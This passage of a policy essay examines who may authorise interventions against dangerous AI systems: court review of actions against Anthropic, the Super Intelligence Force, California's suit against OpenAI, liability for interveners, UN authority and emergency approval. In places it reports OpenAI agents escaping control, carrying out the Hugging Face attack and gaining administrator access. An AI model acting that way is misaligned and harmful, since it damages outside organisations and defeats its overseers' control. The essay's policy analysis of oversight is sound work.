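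Court review gave Anthropic a public statement of the government's reasons and, in California, a remedy. But the California ruling took almost six months from the formal finding and the Washington ruling nearly seven, and customers had to choose other suppliers in the meantime. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, where the evidence is hardest for outsiders to check.

### What authority the Super Intelligence Force has

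Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, celebrated the Washington ruling by writing that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. Nine days later, President Trump named him to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the body, and the other members are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

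Trump's Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal work on AI and has 120 days to report on the risks, the opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The report is therefore due at the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the force will also look at how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing law. Trump has not said what powers the force will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

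Nothing made public so far gives the force authority to halt a model, approve an intervention or hear an appeal. Only Congress could give it those powers, and Clayton has said that the force will explore what Congress might do. The force's members still have the powers of their own offices. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can investigate and sue a developer.

The force would be a poor choice to approve interventions even if it had the power. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes, so it can't check the president independently. Part of its task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, which gives it a reason to be too lenient with American projects and too suspicious of foreign ones. People at Anthropic also wouldn't regard Michael as a neutral judge of the company.

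### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability makes people pay for harm after they have done it. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly.

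No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the admission is accurate, the company counted 80 losses of control, which is not the same as 80 attacks on outsiders.

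The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the state's demands, which include orders to change OpenAI's practices, the profits from any misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. A court could count violations differently, perhaps by the number of people misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalty.

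A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, and it lets both sides argue before somebody independent decides. It can't approve an act in advance or stop a harm that is already complete. Civil penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face might have to bring its own claim to recover its costs. If a future accident does more damage than a developer is worth, no court can make the developer pay the full amount.

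### Whether a safety-motivated intervener should pay on the same terms

Suppose a company disables a rival's agent because it sincerely believes the agent is about to attack a hospital. A court should ask whether the threat justified the damage, and only then whether the company did more damage than it had to. Under the rules that California wants to apply to OpenAI, a court would judge an accident largely by whether the developer took enough care. That test doesn't suit a deliberate shutdown, because an intervener can be extremely careful and still have no good reason to act, or act carelessly in a real emergency.

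A justified intervener may still owe money for the damage it causes. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500 because it had saved its own property at the dock owner's expense. A company that protects its network by shutting down an innocent bank's hijacked server is in much the same position.

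Governments have often escaped this rule. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that a San Francisco official who had blown up a house to stop a fire didn't have to pay for the goods inside. He had acted for the whole city and gained nothing himself, so it was reasonable not to make him pay personally. But the city could have shared the cost among the taxpayers whose homes survived, instead of leaving one household to pay for saving the rest.

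The main objection to making interveners pay is that they would stop intervening. If an act prevents 60 units of harm to the public and does 20 units of harm to users, it is worth doing. But an intervener that has to pay for the harm to users and receives nothing for the harm it prevents has no financial reason to act. If interveners never pay, however, they can ignore the damage they do to other people.

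A public fund could solve much of this problem. It would compensate innocent users, and owners whose systems turned out to be harmless, whenever an independent body had approved the intervention on honest evidence. An intervener that skipped an available approval would pay the costs itself, which gives it a reason to ask first. It should also pay if it hid evidence. The United States already does something similar for vaccines, where a tax on each dose funds compensation for people who suffer certain injuries, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault.

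An owner whose negligence created a real threat has a much weaker claim to compensation, since it is liable for some of the harm. A company that disables a rival's AI system and gains customers as a result should hand over the profit from those customers, even if its warning was correct. Otherwise the compensation system would reward companies for finding dangers only in other people's products.

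### Authority between states

No court can issue a warrant that a foreign government must obey against its own AI project. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) sets out the best-known rules for when outsiders may override a state. It requires right intention, discussed earlier in the case of Bangladesh, and a just cause, meaning large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing that is happening or likely to happen soon. Force must be the last resort, be limited to the smallest scale and shortest duration that will protect people, and have a reasonable chance of success without making matters worse.

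These criteria were written for massacres, but most of them fit AI fairly well. The commission accepted that a state's neglect, as well as its deliberate violence, can be a just cause for intervention. A government could be neglectful in this sense if it lets a laboratory run a system that the laboratory can't control. But it is harder to show that mass death is likely than it is in a massacre, where reporters can photograph burned villages, because a laboratory's dangerous model may look like any other file.

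The commission wanted states to ask the UN Security Council for authority first. The Council can hear evidence from several governments and set conditions, though it has no duty to compensate anyone. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, and two of them, the United States and China, will not vote to let others attack their own AI projects. The commission asked permanent members not to use the veto where their vital interests weren't involved, but each would surely regard its most advanced AI as a vital interest. The Council could therefore authorise action only against weaker countries that no permanent member would protect.

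If the Council is blocked, the commission suggested an emergency session of the General Assembly, or action by a regional organisation that seeks the Council's approval afterwards. A two-thirds vote in the Assembly would be good evidence that the intervener wasn't simply the most frightened or ambitious state. But the Assembly can only recommend action, and an open debate would warn the target. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over Kosovo without the Council's authority, and a separate independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Yugoslavia had no nuclear weapons, though, and a state targeted over its AI systems might.

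A direct channel between governments is a more modest arrangement that would help states avoid unilateral intervention. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. If American officials saw a Chinese agent attacking a power company, they could use such a channel to ask Beijing to stop it. If Beijing agreed, the United States would not have to intervene without consent. China could also explain that the agent had escaped, as OpenAI's agents did, before the United States treated the attack as deliberate.

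The channel doesn't authorise anything or require either side to show evidence. It also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may be especially reluctant to admit that it has lost control of an AI system, because doing so could give its rival a reason to strike.

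### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Companies can make interventions less necessary by letting outsiders check their work. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in its laboratories, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had already learned things about the agents' aims that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs.

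A rival or regulator that fears a model could ask an outside evaluator about it before acting. The evaluator's answer would be more credible than the owner's assurance, and could also reassure people about a harmless project. But evaluators depend on the company for access, and a contract may stop them from talking to third parties. They can recommend halting a training run, but they can't order it. They also need enough time and staff, because a short visit may only confirm what the company already knows.

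On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is nonbinding, as NPR notes. An auditor could produce useful evidence, but the companies didn't set up a body that one of them could ask before acting against another. They could sign a contract that sends disputes over such actions to an independent arbitrator and sets damages for false alarms. They would need to draft it carefully, since competitors who agree to cut off a rival may break competition law, whatever their reasons.

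### Whether approval is too slow or too public

An intervener can object that it doesn't have time for all this. OpenAI's agents went from one captured machine to administrator access in under 13 hours. A committee that meets two days after an attack begins may be too late to stop it, and an attacker that hears about the meeting can move its agents or delete the evidence. The Justice Department reported that during one court-authorised operation against a Chinese botnet, a network of hijacked devices, somebody tried to knock the FBI's equipment offline.

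Secrecy is the easier part of the objection to answer, because approval doesn't have to be public. The judge in the 2021 case knew about the operation before the owners did. A special US court has approved secret surveillance since the late 1970s. By 2012, though, that court had rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications. Its defenders say that judges often make the government change a weak application before ruling, but secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check. An approving body that meets in secret should therefore hear from a lawyer or engineer whose job is to argue for the owner.

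Urgency is a better reason to seek approval afterwards than to skip it. Some existing and proposed US procedures let officials act quickly but require them to stop if they can't then persuade someone else. US law lets the attorney general start emergency surveillance and apply to the court within seven days. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. California's proposals for halting dangerous models would also let officials act quickly, with a court hearing soon after.

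Emergency powers tend to last. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. An AI law could guard against this by requiring new evidence and a judge's approval for each extension, instead of a signature from the official who gave the first order. It should also limit emergency action to reversible measures, such as disconnecting a server rather than deleting model weights, so that officials can undo the action if a judge later finds it was a mistake.

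An intervention can also end before a court reviews it. American courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, with an exception for short actions that are likely to recur. The June controls lasted eighteen days, less time than many courts need to schedule a full hearing. A government could impose a series of brief orders on weak evidence and withdraw each one before a judge reviewed it. A statute should therefore require independent review of every emergency halt, including those already lifted, and let the reviewer award compensation to the users and owner if the evidence was too weak.
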